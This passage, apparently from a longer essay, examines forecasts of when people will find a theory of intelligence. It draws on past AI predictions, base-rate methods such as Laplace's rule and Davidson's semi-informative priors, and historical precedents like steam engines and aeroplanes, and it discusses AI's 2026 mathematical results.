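| Simon and Newell | 1957 | A computer is world chess champion | 1967 | Machine | Missed; happened in 1997 |
| Simon and Newell | 1957 | A computer proves an important new theorem | 1967 | Machine | Missed; happened in 2026 |
| Simon and Newell | 1957 | Most theories in psychology are programs or statements about programs | 1967 | Theory | Missed; partly true later |
| Simon | 1960 | Machines can do any work a man can do | 1980 | Machine | Missed |
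| Good | 1962 | Machines tackle the hardest problems in science | 1978 | Machine | Missed |
| Minsky | 1967 | Artificial intelligence is "substantially solved" | 1992–97 | Machine | Missed |
| McCarthy | 1977 | Human-level AI, after new discoveries | 1982–2477 | Machine | Open |
| Markram | 2009 | A simulated human brain | 2019 | Machine | Missed |
| Legg | 2009 | Human-level AI | About 2025–28 | Machine | Open |
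| Sutton | 2015 | People understand intelligence well enough to design their equals | 25% by 2030, 50% by 2040 | Both | Open |
| Wentworth | 2021 | A core theory of agency (private estimate) | End of 2024 | Theory | Missed |
| Friston and colleagues | 2022 | AI that plans by asking what it will come to believe | End of 2026 | Machine | Missed, if this means general intelligence |
| Amodei | 2025 | Interpretability reliably detects most problems in a model | 2027 | Understanding of particular networks | Open; probably a miss |
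| Simon and colleagues | 2026 | Theorists answer ten open questions about deep learning | About 2036 | Theory | Open |
| Sutton | 2026 | People understand intelligence at a deep level | 10% by 2030, 50% by 2040 | Theory | Open |

None of the fifteen forecasts has come true on time, and eight have clearly missed their deadlines. But only four are purely about a theory, and only two of those four deadlines have passed. In one of these two, Simon and Newell predicted what form psychological theories would take, not whether they would be correct. In the other, Wentworth estimated his own progress. So the long list of failed AI forecasts contains almost no failed forecasts of a theory. Anyone who uses the list to dismiss a date for a theory is assuming that forecasts about theories fail in the same way as forecasts about machines.

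Forecasts about machines have been wrong in both directions. The early ones were far too optimistic. But the trend line in Sutton's slides put a computer Go champion eight or nine years too late, and the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave even odds that machines would do certain mathematical work within 22 years, when it took about three.

### What the forecasters had in common

The chess prediction was the easiest to score, because people agree on who the world champion is. It is much harder to say when artificial intelligence has been "substantially solved" or when people understand intelligence "at a deep level". These descriptions are so vague that a forecaster can miss the date without having to admit it.

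Most of the forecasters had also just seen something work. Simon and Newell's program had proved 38 theorems. Markram had a simulated column running and thought he only had to scale it up. Amodei wrote soon after his researchers had traced a model's steps from Dallas to Austin. A 1982 article in *Fortune*, which Muehlhauser quotes, called this pattern the "first-step fallacy", in which people get something simple to work and assume that a useful thinking machine will follow. The computer designer Danny Hillis visited MIT's AI laboratory in 1974 and found it growing explosively. When he joined as a graduate student a few years later, the problems looked harder, and "the simple demonstrations turned out to be just that."

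"Fallacy" is a little unfair, because a small success does make a large one more likely, and some early neural networks were a first step. But a first step doesn't show how many steps remain, and a forecaster needs to know that to give a date.

Forecasters with a theory of their own usually expected it to succeed, since few people spend decades on a theory they think will fail. Simon expected success for heuristic search, Friston for active inference and Sutton for learning from reward. McCarthy is the main exception, because he thought nobody had yet made the necessary discoveries. Suppose four researchers with incompatible theories each give their own a 50% chance of success by 2040. At most one of the theories can succeed, so the four chances should total no more than 100%. They total 200%, so the researchers are on average at least twice as confident as they should be.

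The forecasters disagreed most about the obstacle to finding a theory. Markram thought it was mainly the size of the computer, McCarthy thought it was a lack of ideas, and Sutton thought it was both. Later forecasters have been more willing to give probabilities, which makes their forecasts easier to score fairly. Markram and the 2026 paper on learning mechanics, however, gave none.

### Studies of AI predictions

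*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a time for human-level AI. Stuart Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range. (This rule would turn McCarthy's "five to 500 years" into 2229.) The resulting dates often differed by fifty years.

Armstrong and Sotala used the data to test two popular suspicions. The first, the Maes-Garreau law, is that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. They rejected it because only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. They found more support for the second, that forecasters always say AI is about twenty years away. Of the 95 predictions, 34 predicted AI in 16 to 25 years, and the 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar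 pattern.

A cynical explanation for forecasts of twenty years is that the interval is short enough to make the work seem important and long enough that nobody will check during the forecaster's career. Muehlhauser (2016), in a separate review of AI timelines, suggests more innocently that people who have no idea how long something will take may say 10 to 50 years, because less than 10 seems too soon without a clear path and more than 50 seems overconfident without a specific obstacle. Judging by eye from a chart, he thought the median forecast date had moved back by about a year every year. Good's forecast date moved back about twice as fast. In 1962 he expected to wait 16 years, and in 1970 he expected to wait about 24.

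People who predict when something will be understood may be similarly drawn to ten years, the interval in both Simon and Newell's predictions about psychology and the 2026 forecast for deep learning. Two examples are weak evidence, but a round number is a reason to ask what the forecaster calculated.

Armstrong and Sotala also mistakenly concluded that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that their public data had no column for expertise. They had apparently misread a column that recorded how each forecaster reached a prediction, in which "expert authority" seems to have meant relying on an expert's intuition without giving further reasons. Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil therefore appeared among both the "experts" and the "non-experts". Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, accepted the correction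 and noted that Grace could find the error because he and Armstrong had published their data.

Armstrong then divided the forecasters by profession. Researchers working on artificial general intelligence put it 10 to 25 years away in 54% of their predictions, futurists in 47%, other AI researchers in 27% and everyone else in 13%. The groups are small, but the people who had chosen to work on general intelligence expected it soonest, perhaps because they knew more or because optimists are more likely to choose that work. The same question arises about the fourteen researchers who forecast a theory of deep learning, since nearly all of them presumably hope to help find it.

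The correction doesn't show that experts forecast accurately. Armstrong and Sotala had a separate reason to doubt that they do. Experts judge well when they do similar tasks repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right, and nobody gets that kind of practice at predicting human-level AI or a theory of intelligence.

Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished grind from insight. Grind is work that mostly needs time and money, such as making a video game, and people can forecast it fairly well. Insight is a new idea, and their example was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Mathematicians seldom tried to predict when someone would prove it. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).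 It is hard to see how anyone in 2012 could have justified that date. Armstrong and Sotala noted that AI might be harder still to predict, because with the Riemann hypothesis everyone at least knew what had to be proved. The same is true of a theory of intelligence. Markram treated his simulation as grind, while his critics mainly complained that it needed insight.

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh later examined five cases in detail in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014). They thought the Dartmouth proposal would have seemed the most reliable forecast of its time, and that by any reasonable standard it deserved more trust than Dreyfus, an outsider who antagonised the field. Yet they judged the proposal wildly inaccurate and Dreyfus very prescient. Twelve years later, Dreyfus's criticism of the methods of the 1960s still holds up, but his claims about what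 digital computers could never do do not. Both a forecaster's credentials and the date on which we check a forecast can mislead us.

Armstrong and colleagues also had volunteers grade the predictions in one of Kurzweil's books. The grades were surprisingly good, but Kurzweil's assessment of his own record was very inaccurate. Simon called his own four predictions a great success, and they too would have benefited from outside grading. In general, Armstrong and colleagues advised forecasters to trust explicit models over bare judgment and to widen their range of dates. They also repeated the mistaken finding about experts, which nobody had yet corrected.

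For his 2016 review of past forecasts, Muehlhauser went back to the original sources and found that optimism about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that later writers often exaggerate how optimistic people were. Most early publications in the field gave no timetable. The excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that copy a specialist's decisions on a narrow task. AI researchers themselves introduced the phrase "AI winter" in 1984 to warn against overselling these systems.

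Some early researchers were also cautious. Claude Shannon, another of the four people behind the Dartmouth proposal, said in 1961 that pattern recognition and translation might require a machine whose individual components had no "simple, easily described functions". That is a fair description of a neural network. Shannon thought such a machine might be very difficult for people to invent, but he gave no date, so a collection of dated predictions would leave him out.

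The collection is also narrow. Muehlhauser used 65 individual forecasts from an edited version of it, and 46 of them came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. The cluster around twenty years may therefore reflect the views of those groups more than those of AI researchers in general.

### Laplace's rule

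Studies of past forecasters help us decide how much to trust a new one, but they don't give a date. Another approach is to ignore forecasts and use only a base rate, meaning how often this kind of event has happened before. We would estimate how likely people are to find a theory in the next $m$ years if they have already searched for $n$ years without success.

Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession gives an answer. It assumes that the chance of success is the same every year, that nobody knows what it is, and that at the start every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After $n$ failures, the best estimate for the next year is $1/(n+2)$, as if we had also seen one extra success and one extra failure. The chance of another failure is then $(n+1)/(n+2)$, and if that happens, the chance of failure in the following year is $(n+2)/(n+3)$. The chance of failing $m$ times in a row is

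$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}\times\frac{n+2}{n+3}\times\dots\times\frac{n+m}{n+m+1}=\frac{n+1}{n+m+1}$$

because every numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it. The chance of at least one success is whatever is left:

$$1-\frac{n+1}{n+m+1}=\frac{m}{n+m+1}$$

Suppose the search began at Dartmouth in 1956. By 2026 it has lasted 70 years, so the rule gives a chance of success of about 5% (4/75) by 2030 and 16% (14/85) by 2040. When Sutton spoke in January 2015, the search had lasted 59 years, and the rule would have given 20% (15/75) by 2030 and 29% (25/85) by 2040.

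Sutton's 25% by 2030 is close to the rule's figure, but his 50% by 2040 is much higher. If no theory has been found by 2030, the rule gives a 12% chance of finding one in the following ten years, while Sutton's numbers imply one in three. Laplace's rule lowers the yearly chance after each year without success, whereas Sutton expected it to rise, mainly because of cheaper computing. His higher figure therefore depends on whether cheaper computing helps people to understand intelligence as well as to build it.

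The result also depends on when the search began. Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021) considers several starting dates for the search for human-level AI. The table uses four of them for the search for a theory, and adds 1879, when Wilhelm Wundt opened his psychology laboratory in Leipzig.

| Start | What happened then | Years of search by 2026 | Chance of a theory by 2040 |
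|---|---|---|---|
| 1650 | Philosophers began trying to represent reasoning with symbols | 376 | 4% |
| 1879 | Wundt's laboratory opened | 147 | 9% |
| 1945 | The first digital computer | 81 | 15% |
| 1956 | The Dartmouth project | 70 | 16% |
| 2000 | Computing power comparable to a brain's became affordable | 26 | 34% |

For human-level AI, 1956 is a natural start date for the search. For a theory, an earlier date makes more sense, since people were trying to explain thought long before they had machines to program. But a year around 1700 brought much less scientific progress than a year does today, so Davidson weights earlier years by population, economic growth or technological progress. With these weights, the years from 5000 BC to 1956 count as only 139 to 220 modern years. If we add those to the 70 years since Dartmouth, the chance of finding a theory by 2040 is 5 or 6%.

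It may also be better to count researchers' years of work than calendar years. If each year of work by one researcher has the same chance of success, the chance of finding a theory by 2040 depends on how much of the research done by then is still to come. If research has grown by 5% a year and continues to, about as much will be done in the next 14 years as in all the years before, and the chance by 2040 is about 50%. Davidson cites growth of 11.4% a year in AI papers, which would raise the chance to 78%.

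Those figures are probably too high, because ideas tend to get harder to find. Davidson prefers to assign the same chance of success to every 1% increase in the total research done so far, so a researcher adds less to the chance in a large field than in a small one. If the total grows at a constant percentage rate, each year contains the same number of 1% increases, and the estimate drops back to about 17%. The growth in AI papers may also be a poor guide to how much effort goes into explaining intelligence, because most of them are about making systems perform better.

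### Semi-informative priors

Laplace's rule gives a younger search much better odds. If the search for a theory of deep learning began in 2012, when deep networks took the lead in image recognition, the rule gives a 40% chance of success by 2036. That is encouraging for Simon and colleagues, but the rule would have given even higher odds at the start of the search. With no failures to go on, it gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% within ten years. Counting months instead of years raises the ten-year chance to 99%.

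Davidson, who wrote his report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, calls this a severe problem, because everybody knows that ambitious research rarely succeeds in its first year. He replaces the 50% with a lower starting chance, $1/N$, which he chooses by looking at comparable projects. In the simplest version, the yearly chance after $n$ failures is $1/(N+n)$, and the chance of success within the next $m$ years is

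$$\frac{m}{N+n+m-1}$$

Laplace's rule is the case where $N$ is 2. Davidson calls the results "semi-informative priors" because they use some general knowledge about research but no information about how close researchers are to the goal.

To choose $N$ for human-level AI, he made several kinds of comparison. He listed eleven major advances that scientists and engineers had worked towards, which took a median of 75 years. Because the list leaves out projects that failed, he took from it both an optimistic starting chance of 1 in 50 and a conservative one of 1 in 300. He also argued that a technology able to transform all work should be rare, because at most a couple have appeared in history, which suggested a starting chance below 1 in 130. He settled on a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as his central figure, and called all these arguments fairly weak.

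The next table applies his formula to a theory of intelligence, with the search again starting in 1956.

| Chance in the first year | Yearly chance after 70 failures | Chance of a theory by 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 1 in 72 | 16% |
| 1 in 50 | 1 in 120 | 11% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 170 | 8% |
| 1 in 300 | 1 in 370 | 4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,070 | 1% |

People who thought the problem was easy should have changed their minds a great deal since 1956. But someone who started with a 1 in 300 chance of finding a theory each year would have expected many decades of failure, and should lower that chance only to 1 in 370. Seventy years without a theory is therefore weak evidence that one is still far away. Anyone who gives a very low chance by 2040 must be relying mostly on an initial belief that the problem was extremely hard.

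The long search is also some evidence that there is no theory to find. Davidson reserves 10 or 20% for the possibility that human-level AI is impossible, and Minsky's view of the mind is a reason to do the same for a theory. Suppose we start with a 20% chance that no general theory exists, and that if one does, the chance of finding it in the first year is 1 in 100. The chance of seventy years without finding it is then 59% if a theory exists, compared with 100% if none does. After those seventy years, the chance that no theory exists has risen from 20% to 30%, and the chance of finding one by 2040 is about 5%.

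McCarthy might object that discoveries come in sequence, so the chance can't be the same every year. Davidson tried models in which researchers have to complete several steps. In these, the yearly chance starts very low, rises to a peak and then slowly falls. After a few decades, their estimates were within a factor of two of his simpler model's, because the number of steps remaining is uncertain and there may be only one. Davidson tested only a few such models, so his results don't fully answer the objection.

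Davidson combined calendar years, research effort and computing power to estimate about an 8% chance of human-level AI by 2036, with a range from 1 to 18%. That now looks much too low. He deliberately left out evidence of how good AI systems were, and they have improved enormously since 2021. Applying his method to a theory of intelligence would likewise leave out evidence of progress, such as the success of μP. But no test measures progress in understanding as clearly as exams measure a machine's ability.

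### How long mathematical conjectures stay open

Davidson also considered mathematical conjectures, statements that mathematicians believe but haven't proved. He had better data for them than for anything else but thought them the least relevant to building a machine. They may be more relevant to finding a theory, since proving a conjecture also depends on insight.

Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* describes a study of conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia. Half of them were still open about 117 years after being proposed, which implies that a conjecture has about a 0.6% chance of being settled each year. In *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, Hisano and Sornette (2012) estimated a 1% chance per year from 144 conjectures in a similar source, 60 of which had been settled. At these rates, the chance of a conjecture being settled within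 14 years is 8% or 13%.

In both studies the waiting times roughly followed an exponential distribution, so a conjecture that has been open for a century is as likely to be resolved next year as one proposed last week. If the wait for a theory of intelligence follows the same pattern, the seventy years since Dartmouth don't help us predict whether one will be found in the next fourteen.

Wikipedia's editors are more likely to list a conjecture that has resisted many attempts than one that somebody proved within a month, so the average wait for all conjectures is probably shorter than the average in these data. Hisano and Sornette also warn that growth in the number of mathematicians largely hides the true distribution of waiting times.

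Hisano and Sornette nevertheless made a forecast that we can now score. It concerned the P versus NP problem, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. An article in *New Scientist* had given about a 50% chance of an answer by 2024, based on 18 famous problems that mathematicians had already solved. Leaving out unsolved problems makes the typical wait look too short. Hisano and Sornette included them and got 41%. P versus NP was still open in December 2026.

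The 41% figure looks too high, though one miss is only weak evidence of that. P versus NP was posed in 1971, and a 1% chance of being solved each year gives a 41% chance over the 53 years to 2024. This match suggests that Hisano and Sornette counted from 1971, although they say they also took the growing number of mathematicians into account. But the problem was still unsolved in 2012, and in their model the chance of a solution in the remaining twelve years was only about 11%.

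Past rates may also be a poor guide to the future, now that OpenAI has announced AI solutions to at least 372 long-standing problems, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports.

Mathematicians know exactly what a proof of a conjecture has to establish, and they can usually agree on when they have one. Without a resolution criterion for a theory of intelligence, people can't even agree on how many years of failure to count. An admirer of AIXI might say that the search succeeded in 2000. Someone who wants one account of brains and machines would say that it has failed every year so far. Someone who thinks a theory will arrive in pieces, as biology did, would say that there is no single year to predict. People have to settle this disagreement before they can choose a value of $n$ for Laplace's rule, and adjusting the rate doesn't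 settle it.

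## Whether capable machines come before the theory

Very capable machines have arrived before a theory of intelligence, much as steam engines and aeroplanes arrived before theories of how they worked. A base rate for finding a theory does not account for machines built in the meantime. Most early forecasters saw no need to consider such machines, because they expected understanding to come first. McCarthy thought a program's abilities reflected what its designers understood, and Sutton's 2015 definition treated finding the theory and building the machine as a single event.

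### Steam engines and aeroplanes

Thomas Newcomen's engine began pumping water from an English coal mine in 1712. It filled a cylinder with steam and then sprayed in cold water, which condensed the steam and left a partial vacuum, so that outside air pressure pushed the piston down. In 1765 James Watt realised that reheating the cold cylinder on every stroke wasted most of the steam, and that condensing the steam in a separate vessel would avoid this. By about 1800 Richard Trevithick was building engines that ran on high-pressure steam, although nobody yet knew how efficient an engine could be.

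In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot argued that an engine gets its work from heat passing from something hot to something cold, and that the two temperatures set a limit no engine can beat. In modern form, the largest share of the heat that an engine can turn into work is

$$1 - \frac{T_c}{T_h}$$

where $T_h$ and $T_c$ are the hot and cold temperatures, measured from absolute zero. With steam at 100 °C (373 degrees above absolute zero) and a condenser at 20 °C (293 degrees), the limit is 21%. Newcomen's engine managed less than 1%. Heating the steam to 200 °C raises the limit to 38%, which helps explain why high-pressure steam was worth the trouble. Carnot reached his result while believing that heat was a fluid that engines don't use up. Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson corrected this around 1850, when they stated the laws of thermodynamics, nearly 140 years after Newcomen.

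Claude-Louis Navier and George Stokes had worked out the equations that govern airflow by 1845, but nobody could solve them for a wing. The Wright brothers tested up to 200 wing shapes in a home-made wind tunnel in 1901 and flew in 1903. In 1904 Ludwig Prandtl showed that air friction matters mainly in a thin layer next to the surface, which made the mathematics manageable, and by 1918 he had a theory that engineers could use to calculate the lift of a real wing. Aircraft designers never needed the answer to one famous mathematical question about the equations, which stayed open until OpenAI's model answered it in September 2026, as Hindustan Times reports.

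In both cases, theorists succeeded because they found out what they could ignore. Carnot ignored the valves, the fuel and even the steam, and Prandtl ignored friction almost everywhere. They also knew what they were trying to explain. Mine owners, for example, already compared engines by how much water each raised with a bushel of coal.

Research on neural networks is now roughly where research on fluids was in 1845. Simon and colleagues point out that researchers know the exact rule by which a network changes and can record every weight at every step, so the obstacle is complexity rather than missing information. A theory of how networks learn needs simplifications like Prandtl's, and the edge of stability may be one. Flight is therefore a fairly good precedent for learning mechanics.

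The steam engine is a worse precedent for a theory of intelligence, because intelligence has no agreed measure like the water an engine raised per bushel of coal. In June 2026 Hector Zenil of King's College London described a test of how well LLMs find the pattern in data and predict what comes next. He said in Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026) that newer models had scored lower than older ones, at a time when LLMs were solving mathematical problems that had been open for decades. The models may have got worse at something important, or the test may measure the wrong thing. Nobody can settle this without an agreed measure, and Zenil called defining superintelligence "the most difficult question".

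### Rahimi and LeCun on alchemy

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, accepted an award at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, for a ten-year-old paper he had written with Benjamin Recht. In his speech he compared machine learning to alchemy, because its methods worked but researchers often couldn't explain why. Dreyfus had used "alchemy" as an insult in 1965, but Rahimi and Recht wrote in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017) that they meant only a way of working that produces practical results.

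In one of their examples, changing the order in which a computer adds up numbers can lead training to a very different network, though it ought to make almost no difference. Another example turned out to be a software bug, in which rounding changed a setting from 0.999 to 1 and the program then divided by zero. They also argued that the standard learning rule has no special merit. Engineers adjust each network until that rule can train it, so a faster rule often does worse on the same network. If they are right, the rule has long been successful partly because engineers discarded whatever it couldn't train.

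Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who then worked at Facebook, called the comparison insulting and wrong. His reply, *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, listed the telescope, the steam engine, the aeroplane, radio and the computer as inventions that came before their theories. He wrote that attacking engineers for lacking a theory was like criticising Watt, who improved the steam engine, for not being Carnot, who later worked on its theory. He thought theorists naturally study simple things and take up a complicated one only when it becomes useful. He also thought the demand for theory had done harm. Researchers had dropped neural networks for more than ten years, even though they worked, because nobody could prove that training them would succeed.

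Rahimi's *Response to Yann LeCun* was milder than his speech. He said the problem was one of teaching rather than theory. In his view, the methods looked like magic to newcomers because experts didn't explain them in small, simple pieces, and he wanted simple experiments and theorems that would let everyone share the same insights. Cohen and colleagues' later work on the edge of stability is the kind of experiment he was asking for.

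LeCun was right that engineers shouldn't wait for a theory, and the last nine years have strengthened his case. But some of the inventions on his list came after relevant theory. Alan Turing described a general-purpose computer in 1936, years before anyone built an electronic one. Radio came before information theory but after James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, which had predicted radio waves. The list also includes only inventions that eventually got a theory. The table gives dates for four of them and adds one that still has no theory.

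| Invention | First worked | Theory | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telescope | 1608 | Kepler's account of lenses, 1611 | 3 years |
| Aeroplane | 1903 | Prandtl's theory of wings, 1918 | 15 years |
| Radio | 1896 | Shannon's information theory, 1948 | 52 years |
| Steam engine | 1712 | Thermodynamics, about 1850 | About 138 years |
| Anaesthesia with ether | 1846 | None agreed | 180 years so far |

If we count from 2012, when deep networks took the lead in image recognition, the same gaps would put a theory of deep learning anywhere from 2015 to 2150, or later if it turns out like anaesthesia. The precedents are therefore a reason to expect a theory eventually, but they are almost no help in predicting when.

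### Results without explanations

Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 only as computer code, because his attempts to get readable text out of Claude had produced more than 250,000 pages. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* predicted that if the code passed its checks, mathematicians would probably accept the proof before anyone fully understood it. A month earlier, OpenAI had announced solutions to at least 372 problems. Hindustan Times reports that the company had given its agents about 4,000, so they solved roughly 9%. OpenAI published the agents' reasoning for only ten of the solutions, and no data on which problems they had failed to solve.

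There are two gaps in understanding here. Mathematicians don't yet follow many of the proofs, and nobody can explain how the machines came to be able to find them. Mathematicians are closing the first gap quite quickly in the case of the Riemann hypothesis. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that people soon cut the proof from 17 million lines of code to 76,000, and that Fields medallists are starting to understand it. (The Fields Medal is the best-known prize in mathematics.)

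Reading a proof doesn't close the second gap. Someone with a good theory of OpenAI's agents could have gone through the 4,000 problems beforehand and picked out most of the ones the agents would solve. No published theory can predict nearly that well, though the company could test candidate theories with the data it already has.

### Machines as the instrument

The technology writer Kevin Kelly thinks capable machines will make a theory possible. *Without a theory of intelligence* (Kelly, 2026) compares AI to the microscope and the telescope, which led to germ theory and the laws of gravity. Researchers can open an artificial mind, disturb it, remove parts of it and build thousands of variants, none of which they can do to a person. Kelly expects these experiments to answer questions such as what the smallest intelligent system is, and whether today's LLMs get 1% or 90% of what is physically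 possible out of a computer chip. He gives no date and accepts that there may be no general theory.

Access to a system is not enough to understand it. Jonas and Kording could do anything they liked to their games console and still missed how it worked. But they had only one chip design to study. With networks, researchers can change one thing, such as the data or the number of layers, then train again and see what difference it makes. This advantage over the console and the brain is the best reason to take Kelly's view seriously.

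Kelly oversimplifies the history, though. He writes that germ theory came "quickly" after the microscope, but Antonie van Leeuwenhoek saw bacteria in the 1670s, and Louis Pasteur and Robert Koch established germ theory about two hundred years later. In between, people had microscopes but lacked the idea that bacteria cause disease. Kelly also says that the lack of a theory of heat held steam engines back for decades. That is partly true, but Watt and Trevithick made large improvements without one. The theory helped most clearly in the 1890s, when Rudolf Diesel set out to design an engine from Carnot's principles.

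### AI finding the theory first

The argument that AI will explain intelligence before people do rests mainly on AI's recent progress in mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) recalls that a few years ago people were mocking the leading models because they couldn't reliably multiply numbers. Within a few months of 2026, AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems. If AI can solve problems that people had failed to solve for decades, the time people have spent looking for a theory of intelligence without finding one is a poor guide to how long AI would need.

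However, those problems came with a statement of what had to be settled. Nobody can write such a statement for intelligence, and finding one may be most of the work. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician Bessis (2026) says that one of his best theorems takes only a few pages to prove once the preliminaries are right, so the achievement lay largely in setting it up. CNA's *From solving to ‘digesting’*, by a mathematician of 45 years' experience, makes a similar point about compressed sensing, which lets hospital scanners build an image from far fewer measurements. Its inventors had to ask whether so few could be enough, and the author doubts that current AI would have thought of the question.

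That doubt is a guess, and guesses about what AI can't do have often been wrong. Some evidence for it comes from physics, where the right starting point is also unknown. According to Defector, an OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens (words or parts of words) without getting a realistic quantum theory of gravity. One failure proves little, since physicists have failed at this too. But *Μαθηματικά και τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, 2026) reports the mathematician Geordie Williamson as saying that an AI-assisted counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in July 2026 showed people they had been approaching the problem wrongly. So a machine that solves a stated problem can also change how people think about the subject.

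The distinction also applies to the open questions about deep learning. Predicting a scaling exponent is much like proving a stated conjecture. An AI could propose a formula, train a few hundred small networks to test it, and try again if it failed, without a person judging any of the attempts. Deciding in what sense two networks have "similar" representations is a question about concepts, and no experiment can show that a definition is the right one. So AI could well speed up parts of learning mechanics long before it helps settle whether Minsky or Bengio was right.

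In April 2026, Simon and colleagues gave three answers to people who ask why anyone should build a theory that AI will find anyway. First, theory is already useful. Second, AI working alone probably won't suddenly solve the subject, and expert humans will stay involved. Third, people who want to oversee AI need a theory that people can follow. The second answer has held up least well, since Quanta Magazine reports that almost all of OpenAI's October results came from a simple prompt. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis fits the second answer better, because Alpöge's expertise mattered a great deal in his repeated attempts with Claude, at least until near the end. The third answer is the most worth keeping because it doesn't depend on how good AI gets.

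### A theory that only machines can follow

Suppose an AI produces a theory of intelligence too long for anyone to read in a lifetime. Given a network's design or a brain scan, the theory correctly predicts what that system will be able to learn. It would pass three of the four tests, because it predicts, guides design and covers both brains and machines, but it would fail the fourth because it wouldn't explain anything to anyone.

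Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that what counts as understanding has always changed. The classification of finite simple groups takes up thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. He suggests that a "village" of mathematicians may be able to interpret what an AI produces in the same way. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI took a stricter view at a meeting in the spring. He said people may soon outsource thinking, but "you have to do the understanding for yourself." The Stanford Daily's *Stanford symposium brings together Fields medalists and AI researchers* (2026) also reports Terence Tao's practical test of understanding, which is whether someone can give a talk about the proof and take questions.

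Tao's test also works for theories, and it is compatible with Nguyen's village because the speaker can pass a hard question to a colleague. The unreadable theory fails the test. Its users would be like sailors who could plan every voyage with perfect tide tables but had never heard that the moon causes tides. It would then be fair to say that a machine understands intelligence and people don't, and a forecast such as Sutton's, which is about what people understand, would not have come true.

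A machine's theory of intelligence that nobody has followed yet might still be shortened, as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis was when it became more than 200 times shorter within weeks. How far the theory could be shortened depends on whether intelligence has a short description at all. Bengio believes it does, while Lillicrap and Kording doubt it.

### Losing interest in the question

Capable machines might also leave people with little reason to look for a theory. Few people argue for this outcome, but Aaronson (2026) comes close to describing it in *The Mathocalypse*. He wants human understanding to stay central to mathematics unless people are happy to let AI models understand and apply the new ideas for them, as many customers would be.

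Something similar happened in chess. Once programs could win by fast calculation, their builders had no need to find out how grandmasters think, the question that had drawn Simon to chess. Engineers may also save little from a theory that made tuning large models unnecessary, because they can already tune a large model cheaply by experimenting on a small one. A theory that pointed to a better design could save them far more.

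So far, deep learning's success has mostly attracted theorists to it, as LeCun's explanation would predict. Research into how something works can also continue long after it is in use. Doctors have had working anaesthetics since 1846, and researchers are still trying to find out how they work. Safety is another reason to keep looking for a theory, because a company that can't predict what its model will do has a problem even if the model sells well.

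A shortage of people may be a bigger risk than a shortage of money. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a declaration published by Tao (2026), 25 Fields medallists argue that solving problems was only ever a means to understanding, and that AI's ideas will never become "fully alive" without mathematicians willing to develop them. Vamsi Pritham Pingali, a professor in Bengaluru, says in The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* that OpenAI's model has "solved entire research programmes" and left young researchers little time to adapt. OpenAI has promised to pay for conferences on understanding its results, but these will need people who have spent years learning the subject. If students stop training as theorists because machines prove theorems faster, few people may be able to follow a theory of intelligence when one arrives.
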